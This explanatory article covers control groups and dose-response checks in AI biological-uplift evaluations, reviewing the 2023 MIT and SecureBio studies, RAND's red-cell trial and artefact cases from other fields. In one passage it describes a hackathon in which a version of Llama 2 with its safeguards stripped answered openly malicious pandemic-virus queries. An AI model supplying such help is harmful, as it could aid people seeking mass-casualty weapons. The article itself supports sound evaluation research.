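# Control conditions and dose-response checks in AI dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations

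## What do dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations measure?

Dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, above all with biological or chemical weapons. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run them, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

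A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do by itself on tasks that represent a serious hazard, usually by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions. An uplift evaluation measures how access to a model changes people's performance, by comparing people who work on a task with the model to others who work on the same task without it.

OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development released in October 2026, on its own. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model correctly answered 78.3% of the questions on biological-risk knowledge that OpenAI had prepared with the firm Gryphon Scientific. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a test of people, in which the organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt hands-on laboratory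 tasks over eight weeks in 2025. Some could use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and the others only the internet. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

A model can perform very well on its own and still make little difference to the people who use it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which 527 non-experts planned fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a pre-release model or only a search engine. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemistry cases and 68% of the radiology cases, but radiology was the only domain in which the plans improved by the margin the researchers had set in advance. An excellent answer adds little for someone who would have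 found it with a search engine, or who fails at a step that text can't help with.

For this reason *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift is the difference in performance between people with the model and people alone. Comparing people with the model to the model alone shows whether the person contributes anything, or whether the model had produced a near-complete solution from the start.

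Researchers test models on harmless proxy tasks that need the same skills as a dangerous task, rather than on the dangerous task itself. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, says that the end-to-end risk is really hard to test, so evaluators rely on "snapshots".

### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

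*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), notes that several leading AI companies and government AI institutes regularly publish evaluation results in "model reports" or "system cards". Such tests are also part of the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside groups such as RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also run or reanalyse tests. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. According to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times, the lab has £100 million in government funding and commitments of up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic.

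Most of the decisions are made under the developers' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do once a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that the April 2025 thresholds were still in use in late October. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it treated them as High in biology and chemistry and therefore applied the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

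Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's planned response includes automated filters on the model's conversations, access controls for trusted users and security measures. The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. For this threshold, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider set of uses. Amazon responded to the radiology result by retraining the model and updating its content moderation. When Amazon repeated the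 test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

These thresholds concern help to people, while much of the evidence comes from models tested alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, quotes OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI calculated a score on the Gryphon questions that counts every refusal as a right answer, to include knowledge that safety training may hide. The adjusted score was 85.0%, above an indicative line of 80%. With this adjustment the model passed the High line on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High classification. Inferring what novices could do from an 85% score on a knowledge test is a judgement, even if a reasonable one. Infobae notes OpenAI's caution that the tests cover specific capabilities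 and do not fully examine the model's capacity for biological harm.

Testing people is slow and expensive, which is the main reason evaluators don't do it every time. Amazon's researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. Active Site's trial tested models from mid-2025, and by November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the trial's participants.

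### Uplift as a comparison of two success rates

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with access to the model and what the same people would have achieved without it. Nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers estimate the counterfactual result from a second group of people who don't have access.

In a hypothetical trial, 200 people with no laboratory training attempt a harmless laboratory task. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to an AI group, which can use an AI model and the internet, and 100 to a control group, which can use only the internet but is otherwise treated the same way. In the AI group 25 people succeed, and in the control group 10 do, so the success rate with the model, p1, is 25% and the success rate without it, p0, is 10%. The control group's rate is also called the base rate.

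Researchers usually express the gap between p1 and p0 in one of three ways. The table shows all three for this trial and for a second invented pair of rates, in which the task is a hundred times harder for both groups.

| Measure | Formula | p0 = 10%, p1 = 25% | p0 = 0.1%, p1 = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p1 − p0 | 15 percentage points | 0.15 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
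| Odds ratio | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | (1/3) / (1/9) = 3 | about 2.5 |

The risk ratio is 2.5 in both columns, meaning that success is two and a half times as likely with the model. But giving the model to 100 people yields 15 additional successes in the first case, while in the second, about 667 people would need the model for one additional success. A reader who has only the ratio cannot tell these cases apart.

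Whether a difference of 0.15 percentage points is trivial depends on how many people try and what a success would mean. The difference amounts to 0.015 additional expected successes among ten people and 150 among 100,000. Calculating these numbers requires the difference, and therefore the base rate.

The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Statisticians like it because counting failures instead of successes just inverts it, here from 3 to 1/3, whereas the risk ratio goes from 2.5 to 0.83. But it is easy to misread, because it is close to the risk ratio when success is rare and can be far from it when success is common. If the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio is 4, but success is only 1.6 times as likely. If no one in the control group succeeds, neither ratio has a finite value, but the difference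 in success rates still does.

In their overview of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues list ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, from a trial with eight to ten people per condition. They also list a ratio of 4.16 for the accuracy of novices on computer-based biology tasks. On their own, these figures have the same gap as the invented headline. With so few people per condition, chance could also have strongly affected the first two ratios.

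Some trials measure the effect as a difference between scores instead of counting successes. Amazon's experts graded plans on eleven-point scales and gave probabilities from 0 to 100%. Gupta and colleagues also decided beforehand how large a difference would count. It had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range (ten points on a scale of 0 to 100), both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an existing plan.

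### Different meanings of "uplift"

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. RAND researchers count any increase in human performance from access to AI, harmful or not. The UK's AI institute focuses on how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic has a similar focus but gives no methodological definition. According to the paper, OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the gain of one model version over another.

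The description of OpenAI is too narrow, at least since 2025. In June of that year, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was concerned about people's abilities, specifically "novice uplift", in which those with limited scientific knowledge might become able to create dangerous weapons. Amazon defines uplift more narrowly than RAND does, as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out a high-consequence attack, compared with using public tools alone.

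Another objection to the word "uplift" is that it suggests a positive effect. Access to AI can also leave people no better off, or make them worse off, for instance by making them confident in a wrong approach, in which case p1 − p0 is negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect", the usual term in medicine and economics, which doesn't imply a direction. Comparing "uplift" results from two organisations requires checking who the participants were and what the control group had instead of the model.

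### The vocabulary of controls and errors

The remaining basic terms concern ways in which a result can mislead, and ways to find out. The examples below extend the invented trial.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI baseline | What people achieve with sources other than AI, such as search engines, papers, videos or human experts | Ten of the 100 people who have only the internet complete the task. |
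| Dose | The amount or strength of AI help | Some participants have one hour with the model and others have ten. |
| Dose-response | The way the outcome changes as the dose changes | Of those with one hour 15% succeed, and of those with ten hours 25%. |
| Negative control | A condition or outcome in which no effect should appear, so that any effect there reveals a fault in the test | The AI group already does better on a skills test before anyone has opened the model, so the groups were not alike. |
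| Positive control | A condition in which an effect is known to exist, so that its absence shows the test cannot detect one | A third group works beside an expert tutor, and if even that group does no better, the trial cannot register help. |
| Artefact | A result that comes from the method of testing and not from the thing tested | Graders give higher marks to long reports, and people with the model write longer ones. |
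| Contamination | Use of AI by members of the control group | A dozen people in the control group ask a chatbot at home, and p0 goes up. |
| Test leakage | The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in what it can look up | The model scores 90% on a quiz because the answers were on a website in its training data. |
| Blinding | Keeping participants, graders or analysts from knowing who had the model | Graders receive the reports without names or group labels. |
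| False positive | The conclusion that an effect exists when it does not | The researchers report uplift, but the draw had happened to put the more skilful people in the AI group. |
| False negative | The conclusion that no effect exists when it does | The model does help, but the task is so hard that nobody in either group finishes it. |

A small oversight can produce an artefact. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI corrected a published score for GPT-6 Astra, its main model, from 61.6% to 59.2% on a biology test that SecureBio had run. Infobae explains that Astra had web search switched on for the original score, while the models in the comparison did not. The 2.4-point difference came from the set-up, but anyone comparing the models would have credited it to Astra.

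### What each error costs

A false positive leads to unnecessary restrictions. Two of OpenAI's biology-capable models give a rough idea of what such restrictions withhold, because GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned parameters that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. Astra refused 29.2% of the Gryphon questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When refusals were not counted as correct, Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. Only organisations that OpenAI approves can use GPT-Rosalind-6, and they must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and proper governance. These restrictions may well be justified if the hazard is real, but if it were an artefact of the tests, scientists outside the approved organisations would be going without those answers with no safety benefit.

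A false negative leads to missing safeguards. The developer can still add filters later if people use the model through a company's servers, but not if it has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap, and McCaslin and colleagues note that decisions to release such models are often irreversible.

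Developers sometimes act before they have a positive result, because a missed hazard could be much worse than a false alarm. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, and on 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. Acting this early lowers the risk of a false negative but accepts more false positives. It makes sense as a precaution, but "cannot rule out" is weak evidence about the model, since a developer can reach that conclusion either because the model is dangerous or because its tests are too poor to show that a harmless model is safe.

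## What can a study without a comparison group show?

A study without a comparison group can show that people completed a task while they had a model, but not how much of their success the model caused. It measures only p1, the success rate with the model, and not p0, the base rate without it. This limitation became important in 2023, when two such studies became part of the debate about whether developers should release powerful open-weight models.

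### Two exercises from 2023

The earlier study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), took place in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four, and each group spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and described how a person might get the materials. The paper's evidence consists of each group's report of what it found.

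From this, Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified any, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But in their methods section, they call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and say that it had no pre-registration, no repeated prompts and no detailed records. Nobody tried any of the steps, and the chatbots had missed an important requirement for one of the viruses. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so some of what they learned may not have come from a chatbot, and there was no search-engine-only group to compare them with.

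A few months later, researchers from MIT and SecureBio ran a hackathon, which Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*. They recruited 17 people from the Boston area, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, and the organisers told them to pretend to have a malicious purpose and make it obvious. They questioned two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, one with its normal safeguards and one, nicknamed "Spicy", with none. They could also search the web.

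The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of the information that someone would need. The normal version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to answer them. All but one participant reported that the Spicy version was much more helpful. None of the 17 participants obtained all the information for any of the possible routes, though one came very close. When the researchers themselves asked the Spicy version about the items participants had missed, it could supply the answer each time.

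The comparison in this study is between two versions of a model. It is good evidence that removing the safeguards changes what Llama 2 will answer. But the instruction to be openly malicious made the gap look as wide as possible, since Gopal and colleagues say that the normal version had the same capabilities despite its refusals. Every participant used both versions and could use an answer from one to write the next question for the other, so the researchers couldn't compare how far people got with each. The hackathon also produced no data on whether people got further with the Spicy model than they would have with a search engine.

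### The objection and the replies

Other writers soon turned these results into claims about cause and effect. The Decoder reported the MIT exercise under the headline *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, although nobody in the exercise had created a virus. A later text, *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, cites the exercise among evaluations that found that AI assistance can improve people's attempts to plan biological attacks. Showing an improvement requires comparing two conditions, and the exercise had only one. *Large Language Models and Biorisk* (2023), in the American Journal of Bioethics, went further, asserting that AI assistants "have been shown to significantly reduce barriers to entry" for people wishing to make dangerous pathogens.

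In late 2023 critics objected to this use of the evidence. They traced the biological-risk citations in a policy paper about open-weight models to company statements without published data, speculation, and the MIT exercise. Some of the cited work was careful. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an overview of the risks, says it remained an open question whether the LLMs of the time were better than search engines at teaching hazardous topics.

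The critics argued that a model adds to the danger only if it provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere and the lack of that information is a real obstacle. A chatbot that explains how gunpowder works adds little, because an encyclopedia explains it too. If nearly all of the difficulty lies in materials, equipment and manual skill, even a perfect tutor would help only a little. Neither of the 2023 studies tested either condition.

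They also complained that research of this kind would produce the same alarming result whatever the truth was. This is a fair complaint about uplift, because the transcripts could have looked exactly the same if the models had made no difference to anybody. But it goes too far as a description of the two studies, since the chatbots could have refused everything or got the science badly wrong.

A co-author of the hackathon paper agreed that a control group with only a search engine would have made the study more rigorous. Another member of SecureBio wrote in a personal post, *Public Weights?* (2023), that the paper did not have a settled message. The paper makes at least two claims that need separating. The first is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which the hackathon supports well. The second is that the stripped model makes people more capable of causing a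 pandemic, and supporting that claim would require a control group.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They accepted that participants could have found the information online or in print, but claimed that LLMs make it quicker and easier to understand, as they do for ordinary research. This is plausible, but showing that LLMs make it quicker also requires a comparison, and nobody had timed people working without a model. The hackathon gives some reason to doubt that the models saved time, because participants lost considerable time to false facts and nonexistent references in the models' output.

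Other defenders said that such tests were meant to prove that something is possible, and that the worry was about future models. If a 2023 model can produce most of the pieces, it is reasonable to expect a better model to produce them more reliably, and useful to know this before the effect is large enough for a controlled trial to detect. Some added that biosecurity researchers keep their most worrying evidence private because publishing it might help an attacker. That is a fair reason to withhold some evidence, but it doesn't explain the missing control group, since researchers can publish how many people succeeded with a search engine without publishing what those people found.

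### Existence proofs and causal claims

A study without a comparison group can show that something is possible, because one case is enough. If a chatbot has given a novice a correct answer once, it can do so. A thorough search that finds no such case is also informative. Uplift is the success rate with the model (p1) minus the rate without it (p0), and p0 can't be below zero, so uplift can't exceed p1. If even skilled questioners can't get a piece of knowledge from a model, the model won't help anyone by supplying it.

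This reading of the hackathon is more reassuring than its authors' own. None of the 17 participants obtained all the necessary information, so the uplift on that outcome was probably not large for those people in those few hours. This is a loose limit, because a group of 17 would still have had no successes about one time in twenty if the true success rate had been 16%. People with more time or a better model might also have succeeded far more often.

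A high p1 is much less informative. Suppose that 20 novices attempt a harmless proxy task with an AI model and the internet, and 12 succeed. The table shows two hypothetical scenarios that could produce this result.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the model and the internet (observed) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Success with the internet only (not observed) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
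| Uplift | 5 percentage points | 55 percentage points |

In world A, a good explanation is on the first page of search results. In world B, the information is scattered across specialist papers and the model puts it together. A study without a control group would find 12 successes among 20 people in both worlds, possibly with the same transcripts. Yet withholding the model would prevent one of those successes in world A and 11 in world B. Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this, because even 2,000 people in the AI group would only give a more precise estimate of p1, which is the same in both worlds.

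Evidence from elsewhere can sometimes take the place of a control group. If many novices had attempted a task without AI and none had succeeded, a handful of successes with a model would be hard to explain by anything other than the model. The 2023 studies couldn't rely on this, because they mostly measured whether people could gather information that was already public. Gopal and colleagues write that online resources and scientific publications contain enough to map out several feasible routes, depending on a person's skills and tolerance for risk. The success rate without AI, which the critics were asking about, could therefore have been well above zero.

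### RAND adds a control group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early study that had a comparison group. RAND formed 12 teams of three researchers, called red cells, who played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. The suggested mix for each cell was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with LLM experience. Three cells worked on each of four fictional scenarios. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND randomly assigned the cells to scenarios and conditions.

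The cells had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, compared with one hour at MIT. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then separately scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They then met for two days, and those who had given the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons before everyone scored again.

The main outcome, "viability", was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). A plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 has only 2.2, even though its ordinary average is also 3. The researchers chose this measure because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

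| Condition | Red cells | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either LLM | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The cells with a model did slightly worse on average. The p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such studies. It is not the probability that the models had no effect. With only 12 plans, the estimate is imprecise. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from their published scores runs from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore evidence against a large improvement in these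 plans, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of LLMs available in summer 2023, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Elsewhere in the report, Mouton and colleagues write more cautiously that their results could not disprove the existence of a risk. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the study's limitations made it more useful as a guide for future research than as a definitive answer.

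Even so, the control group changes how the rest of the evidence should be interpreted. The chat logs contained what RAND calls "unfortunate outputs", in which the models discussed dangerous agents and ways to use them. In a study like the MIT exercise, these would have been the main finding. RAND compared them with public sources and found that they generally matched information already online. Participants' own impressions were also a poor guide. One cell with LLM B said it had obtained the information it needed, but its plan was the least viable of all 12.

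Refusals limit what RAND's result covers. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, and most of its users said they had gone back to the internet, especially for biology. Their scores can't show whether the model lacked useful information or refused to provide it. LLM B refused less, but users had to check its answers and found it slow. RAND did not test any model without safeguards, so its result doesn't contradict the hackathon, which was largely about what happens when someone removes them.

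### The unmatched cells

The RAND study also had three cells that worked on the third scenario with a model but had no internet-only cell of the same type for comparison, so their results can't show how much the model helped. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. The members of a "black" cell were highly experienced with LLMs, including at getting round their safeguards, but had no background in biology or operations.

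| Cell on the third scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black | – | – | 5.24 |

The black cell's plan had the highest score of all 15. But the chat logs and interviews suggested that the cell owed its result mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature and had relied little on the model, so the score is weak evidence that AI is a serious danger in the hands of people who know how to use it. The cell also started and finished late, so only four of the experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

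Even with access to a model, the two inexperienced crimson cells scored lower than the red cells. This doesn't show that the models failed to help, because the same people might have scored even lower with only the internet. Comparing the crimson cells with the internet-only red cell mixes the effect of the model with the effect of expertise.

The extra cells illustrate how much depends on who is in the team. Three cells had the same scenario and the same model, LLM B, but their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. That spread of about four points is far larger than the average difference of 0.22 between red cells with and without a model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of the teams probably mattered more than access to an LLM. With only four control cells, random assignment can't reliably even out differences of this size.

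### The call for better-controlled studies

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues compared four studies of whether LLMs help people gather information and plan an attack. They criticised the MIT exercise for lacking a "critical baseline", meaning a comparison with what people could find on the internet. Of the other three studies, which had this baseline, RAND's and OpenAI's 2024 study of 100 people found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model, but without enough detail to tell whether it was significant.

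Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence didn't support the popular concerns about AI and biological risk. This was a reasonable description of the published studies, but two inconclusive trials and a poorly documented one are also weak evidence of safety. Some of the review's authors worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models. Their recommendations hold whether or not one accepts their conclusion. They called for experiments with clear control variables and realistic conditions, and for research on the whole chain from an idea to physical harm. At the time, they knew of no empirical study that connected access to information through LLMs with the later steps in that chain.

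Later work has partly met this request. Amazon's and Active Site's studies both had control groups without a model, and Active Site's moved from written plans to hands-on laboratory work. Neither covers the whole chain, and no one could responsibly run a study that did. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-Rosalind-6 came from the model working alone. They are more systematic than the MIT transcripts but leave p0 just as unknown.

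## How did other fields mistake artefacts for real effects?

Researchers in drug discovery, virology, disability support and animal psychology have all published striking positive results that turned out to be artefacts. Three of the four cases below lacked an obvious control. The virology study had 218 healthy controls and still went wrong, so adding a control group, as RAND did, doesn't protect against every artefact. All four cases are famous because so little of the original claim held up, so they show how false positives arise but not how common they are.

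### Molecules that blocked every enzyme

Drug companies search for new medicines by testing many molecules against an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) involved in a disease. A molecule that slows the reaction counts as a "hit", and chemists try to develop the best hits into drugs.

By around 2000, chemists had wasted a lot of time on promising hits that led nowhere. McGovern, Caselli and colleagues examined 45 hits in *A Common Mechanism Underlying Promiscuous Inhibitors from Virtual and High-Throughput Screening* (2002). Earlier research had described 15 of them as inhibitors of targets as different as the insulin receptor, a malaria enzyme and a piece of HIV's genetic material. The other 30 came from the drug company Pharmacia.

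These hits had convinced people because the molecules really did stop the enzymes from working, often at low concentrations. The mistake was to infer that each molecule did this by fitting its enzyme specifically. The missing control was an unrelated enzyme, which a molecule that worked this way would not be expected to block. When McGovern and colleagues added this control, 35 of the 45 molecules also blocked several unrelated enzymes. That share overstates how common the problem was, because the selection of Pharmacia molecules favoured those that had already been hits in several screens.

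To find the cause, the researchers used ten times as much enzyme. There were still at least a thousand inhibitor molecules for every enzyme molecule, so the change should have made no difference, and with an ordinary inhibitor it made none. But the suspect molecules became four to more than fifty times less potent, as if there were far fewer of them than the researchers had added. Light scattering and electron microscopy showed that this happened because the molecules had clumped together into particles 30 to 400 nanometres across, far larger than the enzymes. As controls for the microscopy, the researchers also examined a dye already known to clump and a similar dye known not to, and found clumps only in the first.

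A follow-up paper, *A specific mechanism of nonspecific inhibition* (2003), found that the enzyme sticks to the surface of the clumps and that detergent releases it or stops it from sticking. This gave chemists a cheap test, known as a counter-screen, in which they run the same experiment with and without a little detergent. If the detergent removes the effect, clumps probably caused it.

In *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007), Feng and colleagues applied the test on a large scale, screening 70,563 molecules against beta-lactamase, an enzyme bacteria use to destroy penicillin and similar antibiotics. To check the counter-screen, they bought 31 of the molecules separately and retested them, confirming the classification of 29. Babaoglu and colleagues then worked out the mechanism behind every hit in *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis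 of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008).

| Result | Number of molecules |
|---|---|
| Tested | 70,563 |
| Hits | 1,274 |
| Hits that detergent removed | 1,204 |
| Further hits that formed clumps or that the researchers could not reproduce | 33 |
| Hits that bound permanently to many different proteins | 12 |
| Beta-lactams, the chemical family that includes penicillin | 25 |
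| Specific, reversible inhibitors, the kind the screen was meant to find | 0 |

About 1.8% of the molecules tested gave a misleading hit, but genuine inhibitors were so rare that misleading hits made up 98% of all hits. The screen also missed some real inhibitors. Babaoglu and colleagues used a computer model to choose 16 molecules from the same collection and tested them at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray images confirmed how they bound to the enzyme.

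The detergent test needs controls too, because detergent can also weaken some genuine inhibitors. *Aggregating Behavior of Phenolic Compounds* tested 117 plant compounds after first confirming that the detergent had no effect on the enzymes. Three of the compounds blocked one of the enzymes without detergent, but only one of the three still did with detergent. In *Assay interference and off-target liabilities of reported histone acetyltransferase inhibitors*, each run of the test included a compound known to form clumps and two known not to. A steep dose-response curve was another warning sign of clumping, though not a reliable one.

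The equivalent fault in an uplift evaluation is an improvement unrelated to the hazardous knowledge being tested, such as higher marks for the longer and tidier plans that people write with a chatbot. The scores do go up, just as the enzymes did stop working. A counter-screen would remove the suspected cause and leave any real effect in place. For example, an editor who doesn't know which group wrote which plan could give all the plans the same format and length, and experts could then grade them again. If the gap between the groups disappears, presentation probably caused it. The evaluators would also have to include some plans of known quality to check that the editing had not removed real content.

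The unrelated-enzyme control is harder to apply to AI evaluations. A molecule that blocks many enzymes is useless as a drug, but a chatbot that helps with many unrelated tasks may simply be useful, including for biology. An effect on a second task is therefore suspicious only if the model cannot actually help with that task.

### A virus found in patients and not in controls

In October 2009, *Science* published an apparent breakthrough on chronic fatigue syndrome, a debilitating illness of unknown cause. *Detection of an Infectious Retrovirus, XMRV, in Blood Cells of Patients with Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (Lombardi, Ruscetti and colleagues, 2009) reported that most patients carried XMRV, a virus related to mouse leukaemia viruses. Other researchers had earlier found it in prostate tumours.

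| Test | Patients positive | Healthy controls positive |
|---|---|---|
| Viral DNA in blood cells | 68 of 101 | 8 of 218 |
| Viral proteins in blood cells | 19 of 30 | 0 of 16 |
| Plasma that infected other cells | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Antibodies against the virus | 9 of 18 | 0 of 7 |

The odds ratio for the DNA test was 54, with a 95% confidence interval from 24 to 122, so chance could not explain the gap. Four different methods gave consistent results. To check whether stray viral material in the laboratory had contaminated the samples, Lombardi and colleagues compared the genetic sequences from three patients with those of viruses in common laboratory mice and of XMRV from prostate tumours. The patients' sequences grouped with the tumour sequences rather than with the mouse viruses, and the researchers concluded that a contaminant was unlikely.

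The study had a control group but no way to ensure that illness was the only difference between the two sets of samples. If stray virus had got into all the samples equally, patients and healthy people would have tested positive at about the same rate. It could have produced the observed rates of 67% in patients and 4% in healthy people only if the patients' samples had been more exposed to it, for instance through different handling or storage. The comparison with mouse viruses also covered only one possible contaminant and could not rule out XMRV from a laboratory's own stocks.

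The virus had come from a laboratory. *Recombinant Origin of the Retrovirus XMRV* (2011) traced it to a human prostate tumour that researchers had kept alive by transplanting it from mouse to mouse. Early samples of the tumour had no XMRV, but later ones did. The virus had formed when two stretches of viral DNA carried by the mice combined, and the paper puts the chance of the same combination arising twice at about one in a trillion. Laboratories in many places then used cells from this tumour, which released large amounts of the virus. The match of over 99% between patients and tumours had been a warning sign, because a virus that had spread from person to person would have accumulated more differences.

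Other researchers looked for signs of laboratory contamination. A group at Tufts University tested samples for mouse DNA as well as for the virus. According to *The xenotropic murine leukemia virus-related retrovirus debate continues at first international workshop*, every sample that was positive for the virus or its relatives was also positive for mouse DNA. Silverman and Das Gupta, who had co-authored the 2009 paper, re-examined their share of the samples. They found the virus in six of 15 patients, but all six samples also contained DNA from a plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to copy genes. They withdrew their part of the data.

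*Failure to Confirm XMRV/MLVs in the Blood of Patients with Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (Simmons, Glynn and colleagues, 2011) describes the most informative test, a blinded comparison. The researchers collected fresh blood from 15 people who had earlier tested positive, 14 of them patients, and from 15 who had tested negative. A central laboratory processed all the blood in the same way, divided it into coded tubes and sent these to nine laboratories, including those behind the original findings. Many people's blood was in several tubes with different codes. The researchers also added the virus to some samples as positive controls.

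| Test | Earlier negatives now positive | Earlier positives now positive | Samples with added virus detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral genes in plasma, each of six laboratories | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Viral genes in plasma, Whittemore Peterson Institute | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| Virus culture, Food and Drug Administration | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| Virus culture, National Cancer Institute | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
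| Antibodies, National Cancer Institute | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 | – |
| Antibodies, Whittemore Peterson Institute | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 | – |

Only two of the nine laboratories still found the virus: the Whittemore Peterson Institute and the National Cancer Institute laboratory, which had both worked on the 2009 paper. They found it about as often in people who were supposed to be free of it. The other laboratories' negative results were credible because their tests had detected the virus in all the positive controls.

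The difference in the last row, 10 of 15 against 6 of 15, was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), though on its own it might have been mistaken for support for the original claim. The two laboratories' antibody tests also picked out different people, with agreement of 0.01 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Tubes of the same person's blood often gave different results within one laboratory.

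Simmons and colleagues acknowledged that the virus might have dropped below the level their tests could detect. *Chronic Fatigue Syndrome Is Not Linked to Suspect Viruses*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes a larger blinded study that made that explanation much harder to defend. At the 2009 rate, about 99 of its 147 patients should have carried the virus, but the laboratories found it in none of them and in none of the 146 matched controls. Nine people in each group had antibodies that reacted to the virus. The leader of the original research took part in the study and accepted the result.

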